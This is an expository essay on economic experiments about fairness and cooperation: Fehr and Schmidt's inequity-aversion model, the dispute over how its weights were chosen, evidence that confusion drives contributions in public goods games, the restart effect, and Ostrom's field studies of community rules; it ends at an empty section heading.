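Cooperating with a cooperator is at least as good as defecting if β is 1/4 or more. Defecting is always better against a defector, because it yields 1 while cooperating yields zero or less. A player with enough guilt therefore wants to do whatever the partner does. If both players are like this, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt. If only one player is like this, the other defects regardless, so both defect.

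Fairness has removed greed from the game, but it has made fear worse, since a fair-minded person who cooperates with a defector loses money and also resents the gap. To cooperate, he must believe that his partner will do so with a probability of at least

(1 + 4α)/(4α + 4β).

With an α of 1 and a β of 0.6, that is 78%. Under Fehr and Schmidt's limits on the two weights, it is always above 62.5%. A long future does far more to make cooperation safe than a sense of fairness does, since a selfish player in the repeated version of this game needed only 6% when the chance of another round was 0.9.

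### How many people are fair-minded?

Fehr and Schmidt took their numbers from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, neither gets anything. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount. But in the experiments Fehr and Schmidt collected, 71% of proposers offered between 40% and 50% of the money, fewer than 4% offered less than 20%, and responders often rejected low offers.

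According to the formula, a responder rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), so the offers that people refuse reveal their envy. Fehr and Schmidt settled on this distribution:

| Share of people | Envy weight α | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | anything |
| 30% | 0.5 | 25% |
| 30% | 1 | 33% |
| 10% | 4 | 44% |

Fehr and Schmidt inferred the strength of people's guilt, β, from proposers' offers. They set β at 0 for 30% of people, 0.25 for another 30%, and 0.6 for the remaining 40%.

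The formula is too crude to describe how people play the dictator game. It implies that a dictator gives half if his β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below, but about 60% of dictators in an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues gave an amount in between. Fehr and Schmidt say that a curved version of the guilt term would fix this without changing their main results in other games.

If these numbers are right, a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between strangers should end in complete defection. People with a β of 0.25 would cooperate only if they were certain that their partner would too. The 40% with more guilt would need to be at least 78% sure, which they can't be if they know how few people are like them. But some experienced players still cooperate in one-shot games, so with these weights the model predicts too little of the cooperation it was supposed to explain.

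The model does better when one player moves first and the other sees the move. A selfish first mover gains by cooperating if at least one partner in three will reciprocate, and 40% would. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments by Watabe and colleagues and by Hayashi and colleagues in which first movers cooperated much more often than players who chose at the same time. Oddly, the model also implies that, with only a 40% chance of a reciprocating partner, the selfish should risk cooperating first, while anyone with an α of 0.5 or more should refuse because being exploited would bother him too much.

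The second mover's choice is the cleanest evidence that people care about more than their own money. He already knows what his partner did, and there is no later round, so he can't be acting out of fear that his partner will defect or hope of future gain. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, gave this choice to students at Royal Holloway, a British university. Mutual cooperation paid £14 each and mutual defection £10 each, while a lone defector got £17 and his partner £7. Of the 61 students in the analysis, 38% cooperated when their partner had cooperated, which cost them £3 each. Only four cooperated after a defection. An earlier experiment by Clark and Sefton found almost the same rates.

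People who cooperate if others do are called conditional cooperators. Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, cite Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) and other studies as evidence that many people are willing in principle to cooperate in public goods games. Some economists attribute part of that behaviour to confusion.

### Why a few selfish people can sink a group

In the standard public goods game, n people each receive the same amount of money and decide how much of it to contribute. Each dollar contributed pays a dollars to every member, including the contributor. Because a is less than 1, contributing a dollar loses money for the person who does it, and because a is more than 1/n, it earns money for the group. (The Prisoner's Dilemma above is the two-player case with a = 3/4, apart from a constant that changes nothing.)

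A person never contributes if *a* + β is less than 1, because each dollar he contributes returns *a* dollars to him and relieves at most β dollars' worth of guilt.

Suppose k members of the group are like this and everyone else is contributing equally. A contributor who gives one dollar less saves 1 − a. He also narrows the gap between himself and the k free riders, which is worth αk/(n − 1) to him. But he moves ahead of the other contributors, which costs him β(n − k − 1)/(n − 1) in guilt. He keeps contributing only if the guilt is at least as large as the two gains together, or

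k/(n − 1) ≤ (a + β − 1)/(α + β).

All the contributors must meet this condition, so the more any of them dislikes being taken advantage of, the fewer free riders the group can have and still sustain contributions. Fehr and Schmidt also show that if k/(n − 1) is greater than a/2, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute, whatever the others' weights are.

In a group of four with a = 0.5, one free rider makes k/(n − 1) equal to 1/3, which is above the limit of 1/4. Cooperation can survive more free riders in larger groups with a better return. With ten people, a = 0.75, and contributors whose α is 1 and β is 0.6, it can survive one free rider but not two.

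Fehr and Schmidt's numbers imply that when the return on contributions, a, is 0.5, only 2.6% of randomly chosen groups of four would have four members with enough guilt to contribute. They compared such predictions with the last round of a dozen sets of public goods games, which had 1,042 participants. On average, 73% contributed nothing in that round. As the model predicts, fewer people contributed nothing when the return was higher. In Isaac and Walker's experiments, the share was 83% when a was 0.3 and 57% when it was 0.75.

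A theory in which everyone is selfish fits the 73% about as well, and neither theory explains most of the remaining 27%. The fairness model is useful because it shows why people who behave selfishly may not be selfish. If one member of a group free rides, a fair-minded member cannot make the outcome equal by contributing, so he stops contributing.

Much the same happens in markets. In an experiment that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries, nine people each offered a tenth person a share of a sum of money, and the tenth could accept or reject the highest offer. After about five or six rounds, the tenth person was getting all of the money. No single bidder could prevent an unequal result, and even a bidder who hated inequality would rather win the deal than see another bidder win it.

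### Why a few punishers can save it

Now suppose the players can see each other's contributions and pay to reduce one another's earnings, at a cost of c dollars for each dollar removed, where c is less than 1. If everyone is selfish, the option to punish changes nothing, because nobody will pay to punish once contributions have been made.

Suppose four people have $20 each, a is 0.4 and c is 0.2. If all contribute everything, each earns $32. If one contributes nothing, he earns $44 and the others earn $24. An angry contributor can then spend $5 to take $25 from the free rider. This leaves both with $19, which is less than the $32 the free rider would have earned by contributing.

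The threat works only if the punisher would carry it out. Punishing costs him $5 and puts him $5 behind each of the two contributors who did not punish, but it removes a $20 gap between him and the free rider. By the formula, he gains from punishing if his α is above 1.5. He also needs a β of at least 0.6 to be willing to contribute when the others do.

For a group with n′ such enforcers, where everyone else is selfish, Fehr and Schmidt's condition is

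c < α / [(n − 1)(1 + α) − (n′ − 1)(α + β)],

with a + β at least 1 for every enforcer. The enforcers share the cost, so the more of them there are, the less envy each one needs. When the condition holds, the group can sustain any common level of contribution from nothing to everything. Fehr and Schmidt argue that people will settle on full contributions, because no other outcome treats everyone alike and also makes the group as rich as possible.

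Envy makes a contributor stop contributing when he can't punish free riders, but makes him willing to punish them when he can. The threat of punishment from one sufficiently envious person can keep three selfish people contributing.

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested this kind of game with groups of four, a return of 0.4 and a punishment cost of roughly 0.2. The same people played with and without punishment. When they could not punish, contributions fell from round to round, and most people ended close to zero. When they could, contributions were higher from the first round and kept rising, and about 80% contributed everything in the last round. Contributors did most of the punishing, and those who contributed least were punished most.

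Long-run self-interest does not easily explain punishment in that last round, because punishing then could not improve later behaviour. The prospect of future rounds may still have contributed to cooperation, because Fehr and Gächter found more of it when groups stayed together than when they were reshuffled every round.

Using their distribution, and assuming that the most envious people are also the most guilt-prone, Fehr and Schmidt calculate that 61% of groups of four would contain enough enforcers, which they call roughly consistent with the experiment. But the 61% is the share of groups that could sustain full contributions, whereas the 80% is the share of people who made them. The calculation also goes slightly beyond the theorem, which assumes that everyone except the enforcers is selfish, while 30% of the people in the distribution are mildly averse to inequality.

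### Is it inequality that people dislike?

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels proposed instead that people compare their earnings with the group's average. This makes little difference with two players, but it matters in the punishment game. Someone who has fallen below the average can close the gap by punishing anybody, so under this theory he has no reason to punish the free rider rather than a fellow contributor.

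Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin gave more weight to the total that everyone earns and to the person who earns least. In their basic model, a person may even be glad when somebody richer gains more. But concern for the total cannot fully explain why people cooperate. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Blanco and colleagues used, a second mover who cooperates gives up £3 and raises the pair's total by £4, whatever the first mover did. Someone who cared only about his own money and the total would make the same choice whether the first mover had cooperated or defected, yet 23 students cooperated after cooperation and only four after defection. Charness and Rabin's fuller model allows for this difference because people in it withdraw their concern from anyone who has misbehaved.

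Rabin had earlier built a theory in which people reward kind intentions and punish hostile ones. It covers only two players who choose simultaneously. Fehr and Schmidt point out that, if applied to games where one player moves first, it allows the second to cooperate after the first defects, which almost nobody does. Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher later developed a version without this flaw.

An ultimatum experiment by Sally Blount separated the effect of intentions from that of inequality. Some responders knew that their partner had chosen the offer, and others knew that a random device had. Some people rejected unequal offers from the random device, so they disliked the inequality itself. But responders demanded noticeably more when their partner had chosen the offer. Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions matter and suggest that the weights α and β can represent both dislike of inequality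 and reactions to intentions. The weights may then change with the situation, in which case weights measured in one game would be poor predictors of behaviour in another.

Levine, in *Behavioral Mechanism Design as a Benchmark for Experimental Studies*, assumes that most games contain selfish players, players who choose at random, and ethical players who will do their part for the common good up to a point, rather than players who dislike inequality. He set the model's parameters using dictator games and attitudes to risk, then applied it to fifteen other experiments, including public goods games with and without punishment, and reports a good fit. His model assumes very different motives but also accounts for much of the same evidence, which is a reason not to treat the inequality formula's success as proof that people dislike inequality.

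### The quarrel over the numbers

Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, argue that experimental economists should be more rigorous, using the research on inequity aversion as a case study. They accept that social preferences exist but criticise how Fehr and Schmidt supported this theory, especially how they chose the weights.

The ultimatum data do not determine a unique distribution. Fehr and Schmidt agree, and say they never claimed otherwise. They say they picked one distribution that fitted and made what they had called an "admittedly rather crude" first check against other games. Binmore and Shaked also objected that later papers by Fehr, Schmidt and their coauthors used different numbers, with 60% of people entirely selfish and 40% having an α of 2 and a β of 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt answer that the later games were too tedious to solve with four types of people, that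 they used the new numbers consistently in three papers, and that those papers used the theory to interpret results, not to test it.

The change affects the model's predictions. In the punishment game above, one person with an α of 2 is enough to enforce contributions, so the simpler distribution implies that 87% of groups could sustain them, compared with 61% under the original. The simpler distribution also fits the ultimatum game less well. Under it, a selfish proposer would earn as much on average by offering next to nothing as by offering 40%, but real proposers almost never offer next to nothing.

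Binmore and Shaked also criticised the comparison with Fehr and Gächter's results for using the groups that stayed together, which cooperated more. Fehr and Schmidt replied that their theory allows any level of contributions once a group has enough enforcers, so lower contributions would not contradict it. That is true, but it means that high contributions support the theory less than they seem to.

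The exchange ended without agreement. Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, called the critique deeply flawed. Binmore and Shaked, in a rejoinder also titled *Experimental Economics*, noted that neither reply had challenged their facts and argued that the remaining question was whether this was a scientific way to proceed. The critics have the better case on the numbers. But the main theoretical results survive, because the power of one free rider in a small group, or of one determined punisher, does not depend on the exact number of people of each kind.

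Binmore and Shaked think, alternatively, that people bring social norms into the laboratory and drop them if they don't lead to an equilibrium. Fehr and Schmidt also reasonably object that this account can fit almost any result unless somebody specifies beforehand which norm will apply in which game.

### Does the same person behave the same way?

Most of these tests compare one group of people playing one game with a different group playing another. If the theory predicts that 40% of people will act fairly in both games, and about 40% of each group does, the theory appears to succeed, even if the people who act fairly in one game would not do so in the other.

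Blanco and colleagues removed this uncertainty by having each student play four different two-person games, without learning any results until the end. They measured envy by which ultimatum offers a student would reject. To measure guilt, they asked students to choose repeatedly between taking £20, which left the other person nothing, and an equal split, which ranged from £0 to £20 each. They then used each student's envy and guilt weights to predict that student's other choices.

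| Choice | Who should make it | Number who should | Number who did | Match by individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | β above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 of the 33 offered half |
| Contribute nothing to the public good | β below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 7 of the 20 contributed nothing |
| Cooperate as first mover | α below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 of the 30 cooperated, and 11 of the other 31 |
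| Cooperate after the partner cooperates | β above 0.3 | 41 | 23 | 19 of the 41 cooperated, and 4 of the other 20 |

(The first row leaves out two students who offered more than half. The prediction for first movers assumes that they knew how common guilt was among the others.)

In the first three rows, the differences between the actual and predicted totals could be due to chance, but the model does poorly at predicting who makes which choice. Thirteen of the 20 students predicted to give nothing to the public good gave something. Students with little envy were no more willing to cooperate first than the rest, which counts against the model's odd implication that people who don't mind being behind should go first. In the last row, far fewer people reciprocated than the model predicts, but guilt did help to predict who would.

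The students' choices were not random, since those who answered cooperation with cooperation also made higher ultimatum offers, contributed more to the public good and cooperated more often as first movers. Nine of the 61 were cooperative in all these choices and eleven in none. Blanco and colleagues suggest that the inequality formula reproduces the effects of several motives, each of which matters in a different game, and that a person strongly moved by one of them need not have the others.

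One choice per game is a noisy measure of a person's character, and 61 students is a small sample, so the study may have missed some real correlations. Even so, the lack of correlation between envy and guilt (−0.03) is a particular problem for the model, because an enforcer in the punishment game needs plenty of both. If Fehr and Schmidt's distributions of envy and guilt are right but the two weights are independent, the share of groups with enough enforcers drops from 61% to about 22%. The model also rules out having more guilt than envy, but 23 students did.

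More recent estimates suggest that people are, on average, less envious than Fehr and Schmidt supposed. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates of the model's weights from 40 articles. The average α was 0.467, with a 95% interval from 0.302 to 0.642, compared with an average of 0.85 in Fehr and Schmidt's original distribution. The average β was 0.331, close to the original 0.315.

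A person with these average weights would match a partner's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma above only if he were 90% sure the partner would cooperate. He would contribute nothing in a group of four with a return of 0.5, and he would not punish a free rider on his own at a cost of 0.2. But average weights predict group behaviour poorly, because the model's results depend on whether a group happens to contain one free rider or one fierce punisher.

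The formula also leaves out time. Researchers have since added its two terms to the rewards of artificial agents that learn in Markov games, but Fehr and Schmidt built the original to describe where behaviour settles after several rounds. They acknowledge that it cannot explain how people get there. In public goods games without punishment, people usually begin by contributing a good deal and contribute less as the rounds go by, although the payoffs never change.

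## The view that people are confused and learn to stop contributing

Experimenters have seen contributions decline in hundreds of public goods games. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021) combines data from 237 published games with 17,940 participants. The average contribution was 49% in the first round and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round.

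If most contributors are conditional cooperators, contributions decline because people are disappointed. They expect others to contribute, find free riders in their group, resent earning less than them, and cut back. Sceptics argue that many contributors misread the game. They think contributing will earn them money, or aren't sure, and stop as they learn that it doesn't. On this view, players are getting better at the game rather than losing goodwill. Burton-Chellew and West call this the "confused learners" hypothesis and note that it is almost as old as the public goods game itself.

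The two accounts are hard to tell apart because a player whose groupmates contribute little sees both that they are free riding and that his own earnings are poor. If he gives less in the next round, he could be reacting to either.

### How quickly people should learn

Burton-Chellew and West found that the accounts make different predictions about how fast contributions decline. Suppose three players have 20 coins each, and every coin contributed pays 0.4 coins to each of them. A player who contributes everything gets 8 coins back, so contributing costs him 12. His two groupmates can add at most 16 coins to his earnings. His own choice therefore determines 12 of the 28 coins by which his earnings can vary, or 43%. In a group of twelve, contributing everything still costs him 12 coins, but the others can add up to 88, so his own choice determines only 12% of the range. His earnings now depend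 mostly on how generous his groupmates happen to be, which makes the cost of contributing harder to notice.

For a group of n people and a return of a on each coin, this "influence" is

(1 − a) / [(1 − a) + a(n − 1)].

People who learn from their own earnings should learn faster when their contributions affect those earnings more, as in small groups and when the return is low. Burton-Chellew and West argue that fairness predicts no such pattern, because conditional cooperators care how much others give, and so the speed of the decline in contributions should depend on who is in the group.

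In an experiment to see how pure learners behave, 216 people at Oxford played a public goods game without knowing it. Each chose how many of 20 coins to put into a virtual "black box", which returned some coins according to a formula with an apparent element of chance. This element was really the other players' contributions. The players had no social reason to contribute and could improve only by trial and error. Afterwards, at most five described the experiment in social terms, while 57% thought it was about risk, gambling or investing.

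| Group size | Return a | Influence | What happened over 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | fell from 46% to 15% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | ended just over 50% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | ended just over 50% |

People who knew nothing of any group produced the familiar decline when their influence was high, and on average they learned nothing when it was low. (The method isn't perfectly clean. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (2022), the same two researchers point out that participants can unwittingly affect what the others learn.)

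The 237 published games showed the same pattern. Contributions fell faster in smaller groups and when the return was lower, and influence predicted the speed of the decline better than group size and return did as separate factors. Influence mattered less when players could see what their groupmates earned. This is to be expected, because free riders always earn more than contributors in the same group and anyone can learn from the comparison. Burton-Chellew and West also tried a range of models based on fairness or altruism, including some in which people are more patient with free riders when contributions do more good, but none fitted nearly as well.

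The part of this test that concerns the return is weaker than it looks, because a high return should help to preserve cooperation even among people who understand the game perfectly. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a fair-minded contributor tolerates a larger share of free riders when the return is higher. The effect of group size is harder for the fairness view to explain. If a fixed share of people are selfish, large and small groups have about the same share of free riders, so the formula gives no reason why cooperation should fade more slowly in large groups.

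Burton-Chellew and West also found ten games, with 255 participants, in which each coin contributed returned more than one coin to the contributor. Contributing everything is then best for both the player and the group, so there is no dilemma. Yet people began by contributing only 66% of their coins, and moved towards the profitable choice faster when they had more influence. Kindness can't explain why they held back. Spite could, but confusion is a simpler explanation.

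### Their own earnings or other people's choices

An earlier paper, *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* (Burton-Chellew, Nax and West, 2015), compared the two accounts player by player. It tested which of several possible rules best predicted what individuals did when they had different amounts of information. A rule for increasing one's own income predicted best. Conditional cooperation disappeared when the consequences of contributing were clearer, and the remaining social preferences looked more antisocial than prosocial. In *Confusion about money*, a University of Oxford article by Narain, Burton-Chellew says the results "do not necessarily mean that humans are selfish rather than altruistic", only that games like these can't show that they are altruistic.

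A later experiment, reported in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022), separated the two kinds of information more directly. It put 616 participants in Lausanne into groups of four for nine rounds, with a return of 0.4, and varied what players saw after each round.

| Players saw | Fall per round, in percentage points | Groups with a clear downward trend |
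|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.0 | 24% |
| Groupmates' contributions | 1.9 | 36% |
| Their own earnings | 3.6 | 70% |
| Both | about 3.4 | 65% |

Showing players their own earnings as well as their groupmates' contributions made contributions fall by an extra 1.5 points a round. Anyone who understands the rules can work out their own earnings from those contributions, so the added information should have changed nothing. This result is the best single piece of evidence for the sceptics, because the game was completely standard.

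But Burton-Chellew and Guérin go too far when they call the effect of seeing other people's contributions negligible. Contributions fell almost twice as fast in groups that saw them as in groups that saw nothing. The difference was not statistically significant, but only 21 groups saw nothing, and the experiment can't rule out an effect of about two points a round.

They also asked 568 of the participants what had motivated them. 54% said they had wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, and another 6% said they had wanted to earn more than others. The other 40% said they had wanted equal outcomes or the most money for the group. People may flatter themselves when they answer such questions, but 40% is still a lot to explain away if we assume people are self-interested.

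### Cooperating with computers

Before the Lausanne participants played with other people, they played one round with three computers that contributed at random. They lost 60% of each coin they contributed, and the experimenters told them that nobody else would gain or lose by their choice. Still, 82% contributed something, and the average contribution was 41% of the endowment.

This casts doubt on the main method for identifying conditional cooperators, the "strategy method". Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr introduced it to measure how people respond to others' contributions without having to know what they expect others to contribute. Each participant fills in a table with what they would contribute if the others contributed an average of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20 coins. Usually about 60% of people contribute more when the others contribute more.

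*Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) found the same types of people when the groupmates were computers. The sample was small, but *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin, 2022) confirmed the result in a much larger experiment, in which 845 people filled in the table twice, once for human groupmates and once for computers.

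| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 34% | 30% |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Never contributed | 10% | 17% |

Only 7% of participants matched people's contributions and gave computers nothing, as a fair-minded person who understood the game would. When the table for the computers came already filled in with zeros, 70% of participants changed them, so giving to computers was not just a result of laziness in filling in the form.

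In the Lausanne experiment, 72% wrongly said that a player who wants to maximise his earnings in a single round should, at least sometimes, base his contribution on what the others give. That would be good advice in a Stag Hunt, or for a project that succeeds only if enough people join in. Players may have mistaken the game for one of these situations, which may be more familiar than a public goods game. A selfish person who makes that mistake has a reason to copy his groupmates, even if they are computers.

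But giving to a computer doesn't prove that someone has misread the payoffs. He may be following a habit of doing his share that he learned among people, or he may not believe the experimenter. Burton-Chellew and his colleagues reply that both possibilities make games with people equally hard to interpret, since someone who applies a habit to a computer could also apply it to a stranger he will never meet again. They are right that the contributions then can't be taken as a considered judgement about fairness. But there is less reason to expect experience with the payoffs to remove a habit of cooperating than to correct a mistake about money.

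### The case for kindness

In 1995, James Andreoni made the first systematic attempt to separate kindness from confusion. In one version of his game, he paid players according to how their earnings ranked against the others', so contributing could only help rivals and lower the contributor's own rank. Contributions in that version could hardly be due to kindness. Andreoni compared it with the ordinary game and estimated that about three quarters of players were cooperative, and that about half of those were confused. The other half understood that they would earn more by free riding but chose to cooperate anyway.

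Urs Fischbacher and Simon Gächter showed in 2010 that contributions can decline without any confusion. They measured people's willingness to match others with the strategy method, asked them during the repeated game what they expected their groupmates to give, and used both to predict their contributions. Many people were imperfect matchers, who wanted to give a little less than the others. This alone can make contributions decline, even if there are no free riders and nobody learns anything about the payoffs. Suppose everyone expects the others to repeat last round's average and contributes 94% of it. A group that starts at 49% will fall to 28% by the tenth round, which is about the average for published games. The strategy method is the weak point, because someone who would match a computer just as readily may not be expressing a preference about people.

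The most direct way to test for confusion is to remove it. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told half of their participants outright that contributing nothing would maximise their own income whatever the others did, and explained why. Those participants still contributed 37% of their money over ten rounds, compared with 46% among the rest, and two thirds of them were conditional cooperators. With only 93 people, the experiment was too small to show whether the gap between 37% and 46% was due to chance. The 37% is the more telling number, because these players had the answer in front of them. (Some may not have taken it in, however, since the explanation did not significantly improve their scores on questions about the game.)

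In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) let participants play only after they had answered every question in a quiz correctly. No more than 4% then misunderstood the game. The researchers concluded that social preferences drive contributions when people play with other people, and that social norms may explain contributions when they play with computers.

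Two letters challenged Wang and colleagues within months. *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that 74% of the participants in the second experiment passed the quiz but failed the older question about whether the best contribution depends on what others give. It also cited an experiment with 2,042 people in which about 40% failed a question much like the one Wang and colleagues had used. *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (Fosgaard and Wengström, 2024) objected that there was no comparison group with the usual, shorter instructions, and that people had again given substantial amounts to computers. In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang and colleagues answered that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

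That is good advice for designing experiments, but it doesn't settle what happened in the hundreds already published. Participants can evidently work out the best contribution in a given case without seeing that it is the same in every case. It is also not very reassuring that only 2.8% of participants in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reported that they had not fully understood their task, because people who mistake one game for another will usually think they understand it.

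The most useful experiment tries to measure how much each motive matters. *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?* (Katuščák and Miklánek, 2022) kept all the groupmates human and removed possible motives one at a time. First, people responded to their groupmates' choices. Then people outside the group made the decisions that set the groupmates' contributions, so there were no kind intentions to reward. Next, a computer picked the groupmates' contributions at random, so there was no example to follow, although a player could still avoid inequality by matching them. Finally, people responded to random numbers unrelated to the group's contributions.

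Many people still gave more when the random number was higher. Based on how strongly people responded at each step, Katuščák and Miklánek attribute about two thirds of conditional cooperation to confusion or to anchoring (letting an irrelevant number sway a decision). They attribute about a quarter to dislike of inequality, a tenth to conformity and almost nothing to reciprocity. When different people faced the first and last conditions, the share for confusion and anchoring was 59%, and among those who understood the instructions well it was 45%. These estimates depend on the assumption that the effects of the motives add up, which they may not. Even so, they fall on either side of Andreoni's estimate of one half, and they suggest that confusion matters but doesn't explain everything.

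### The restart effect

In 1988, Andreoni found that contributions jumped when he unexpectedly restarted a game, especially among players who stayed in the same group, and then began to fall again. Other experimenters have found the same. This "restart effect" has become important evidence against the idea that people are simply learning, because a player who has learned that contributing loses money should not forget it when the experimenter announces another ten rounds.

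Conditional cooperators might treat a restart as a chance to begin again on better terms. Experimenters who asked players what they expected of their groupmates found that a restart revived optimism, mostly among those who had been most hopeful at the beginning. A selfish player could also have a reason to contribute after a restart, because the others might respond in the new rounds.

In *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, Burton-Chellew tested these ideas by changing what players could see and whom they played with. The jump disappeared when contributions were invisible and so could not influence anyone. It still occurred when people knew their groupmates were computers programmed to reproduce human decisions. He concluded that the effect comes from both strategy and mistaken beliefs about the payoffs.

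Fairness does not easily explain the result with computers. The result with invisible contributions is less decisive than Burton-Chellew's title suggests, because someone who sincerely wanted to restore cooperation would also see little point in setting an example nobody could see. The confused-learner account now assumes that players try to influence one another as well as learn from their earnings, so it no longer explains the restart effect by learning alone.

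A similar pattern appears outside the laboratory among people who have known the rules for years. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 7,108 borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. They borrowed in groups, typically of five, and if a group failed to repay in full, all its members lost access to future credit. Each member therefore had a reason to let the others cover part of his share. Among groups that took out another loan, the share of the scheduled payment that arrived within 30 days fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points a month during a loan, then rose by 4.24 points when the next loan began. The decline became steeper with each new loan.

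Members described one another as "relaxed" and "tired of paying". Sabin and colleagues argue that motivation fades and that a restart renews it for a while, partly because the lender's staff remind everyone of their responsibilities before each new loan. They point out that learning should accumulate from one loan to the next and would not reverse every time. Lack of money doesn't explain the pattern well either, because the same pattern appeared in how promptly groups made any payment, however small.

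Unlike a player in a public goods game, a borrower whose payment saves the group's credit may gain more than he pays, so even a selfish member can have good reason to contribute. Repayment also often improved in the last months of a loan, whereas laboratory contributions would be lowest at the end. The loans in Sierra Leone therefore can't explain why students in Lausanne stop contributing, but they do show that cooperation can fade, recover and fade again among people who understand what they stand to lose.

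### What the games would be measuring

If the sceptics are even partly right, economists who infer social preferences from public goods games are partly measuring misunderstanding. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, when the return is 0.4, a person contributes only if his guilt weight β is at least 0.6. Of the 845 participants in Lausanne, 76% cooperated conditionally with other people, and an economist who saw only that behaviour might assign all of them a β of at least 0.6. But only 7% cooperated conditionally with people and gave nothing to computers. The true share with that much guilt could be anywhere between 7% and 76%, because a person who gives to computers by mistake may also care about people.

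Other evidence for fairness is harder to attribute to confusion. Someone who turns down a small share of money in an ultimatum game knows that he will get nothing, and the second movers in Blanco and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma had only to choose between two known outcomes. Fehr and Schmidt took their original weights from ultimatum games. Confusion may even explain why the formula failed for the students who contributed to a public good although their guilt was too weak to give them a reason to.

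The confused-learner hypothesis explains much less about punishment. It can explain why free riders start contributing once others punish them, since they learn from their own earnings that free riding has become expensive. But paying to punish also lowers the punisher's earnings, so people who learn only from what they earn should stop doing it. Mistakes about the payoffs also would not explain why contributors target those who gave least.

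Groups that can talk usually contribute more, which is also hard to explain if people contribute mainly because they are confused. In that case, talking should speed up the decline, because players can point out to each other that every coin they contribute loses them money.

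## The view that rules, talk and norms sustain cooperation

Groups that can talk face to face contribute more than silent ones, even in the last round. Ostrom counts this among the core facts that a theory of collective action has to explain. Players use the conversation to work out the best joint plan, extract promises and scold the group when somebody has cheated. Nobody enforces the promises, so a selfish player who understands the game should ignore them.

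Ostrom argues that people who share a resource can change the game they are in. They can make rules, monitor one another and punish offenders. They may also feel bound by norms, which she defines as shared understandings about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) points out that investigators deliberately separate the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas people who share a resource can usually talk to one another.

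### The rules that fishers and farmers make

Ostrom's research group at Indiana University screened more than 500 case studies and coded the rules of 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Of the fishing groups, 33 had rules about who could fish and how, and 11 had none. Ostrom's group later collected data on 229 irrigation systems in Nepal. The systems run by farmers generally produced more rice, distributed water more evenly and were in better repair than those run by government agencies.

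None of the 33 fishing groups in Ostrom's (1998) *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* used the quotas that fisheries economists usually recommend, which divide an estimated safe catch among the crews. All of them assigned fishers to particular places. Nine set a size limit for fish, seven rotated the fishing spots and seven opened spots only in certain seasons. Thirty admitted only people who lived nearby. James Wilson and colleagues likewise found that none of 30 traditional fishing societies limited how much anyone could catch. Irrigators behave similarly. Of 37 irrigation systems with enough information, 19 gave each farmer a fixed time slot, 13 used a fixed order of turns, and 5 gave each farmer a percentage of the water. Rules about quantity are more common for forest products and stored water, because people can measure how much there is.

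This makes sense if the main difficulty is monitoring. A quota works only if somebody knows how many fish are in the sea and how many each boat has landed. But anybody can see a boat in the wrong place, and any boat fishing during a closed season is breaking the rule. When farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, only two need to watch at any moment, and the one whose turn comes next has a good reason to do it. Ostrom also describes Native American fishers on the West Coast of the United States who ask over short-wave radio whether anyone has seen a particular person's illegal net, knowing that most of the fleet is listening.

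The penalties look quite different from those in the theory of repeated games. Ostrom's group did not find a single case of Grim, the strategy of answering one defection by defecting forever. Fines tended to be very low for a first offence and to rise with repeated offences, which is sensible where people make honest mistakes. But penalties of some kind seem to matter, since all seven irrigation systems that did not punish offenders performed poorly.

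One objection is that making and enforcing rules is itself a public good, so a selfish fisher should let his neighbours attend the meetings and confront the cheats. Some groups deal with this by paying a guard. In a study of 279 village forest councils in Kumaon, India, the number of months a council employed a guard was the most important influence on the condition of its forest. In the Philippines, only 6 of 30 small irrigation systems had guards, compared with 7 of the 10 largest. Guards are a partial answer to the problem of large groups, where cooperation tends to collapse in laboratory experiments, but villagers still have to raise the money to pay them.

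The field evidence shows that ruin is not inevitable, but it is weaker evidence that rules prevent it. Communities whose members already trust one another may find it easier to agree on rules and to look after a forest. Ostrom also spent years looking for specific rules associated with success, but gave up because the rules varied so much from place to place. She instead found broader regularities, such as clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, a say for users in changing them, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start small. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás later examined over 100 studies of these regularities and found that two thirds supported them.

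### Talk and fines in the laboratory

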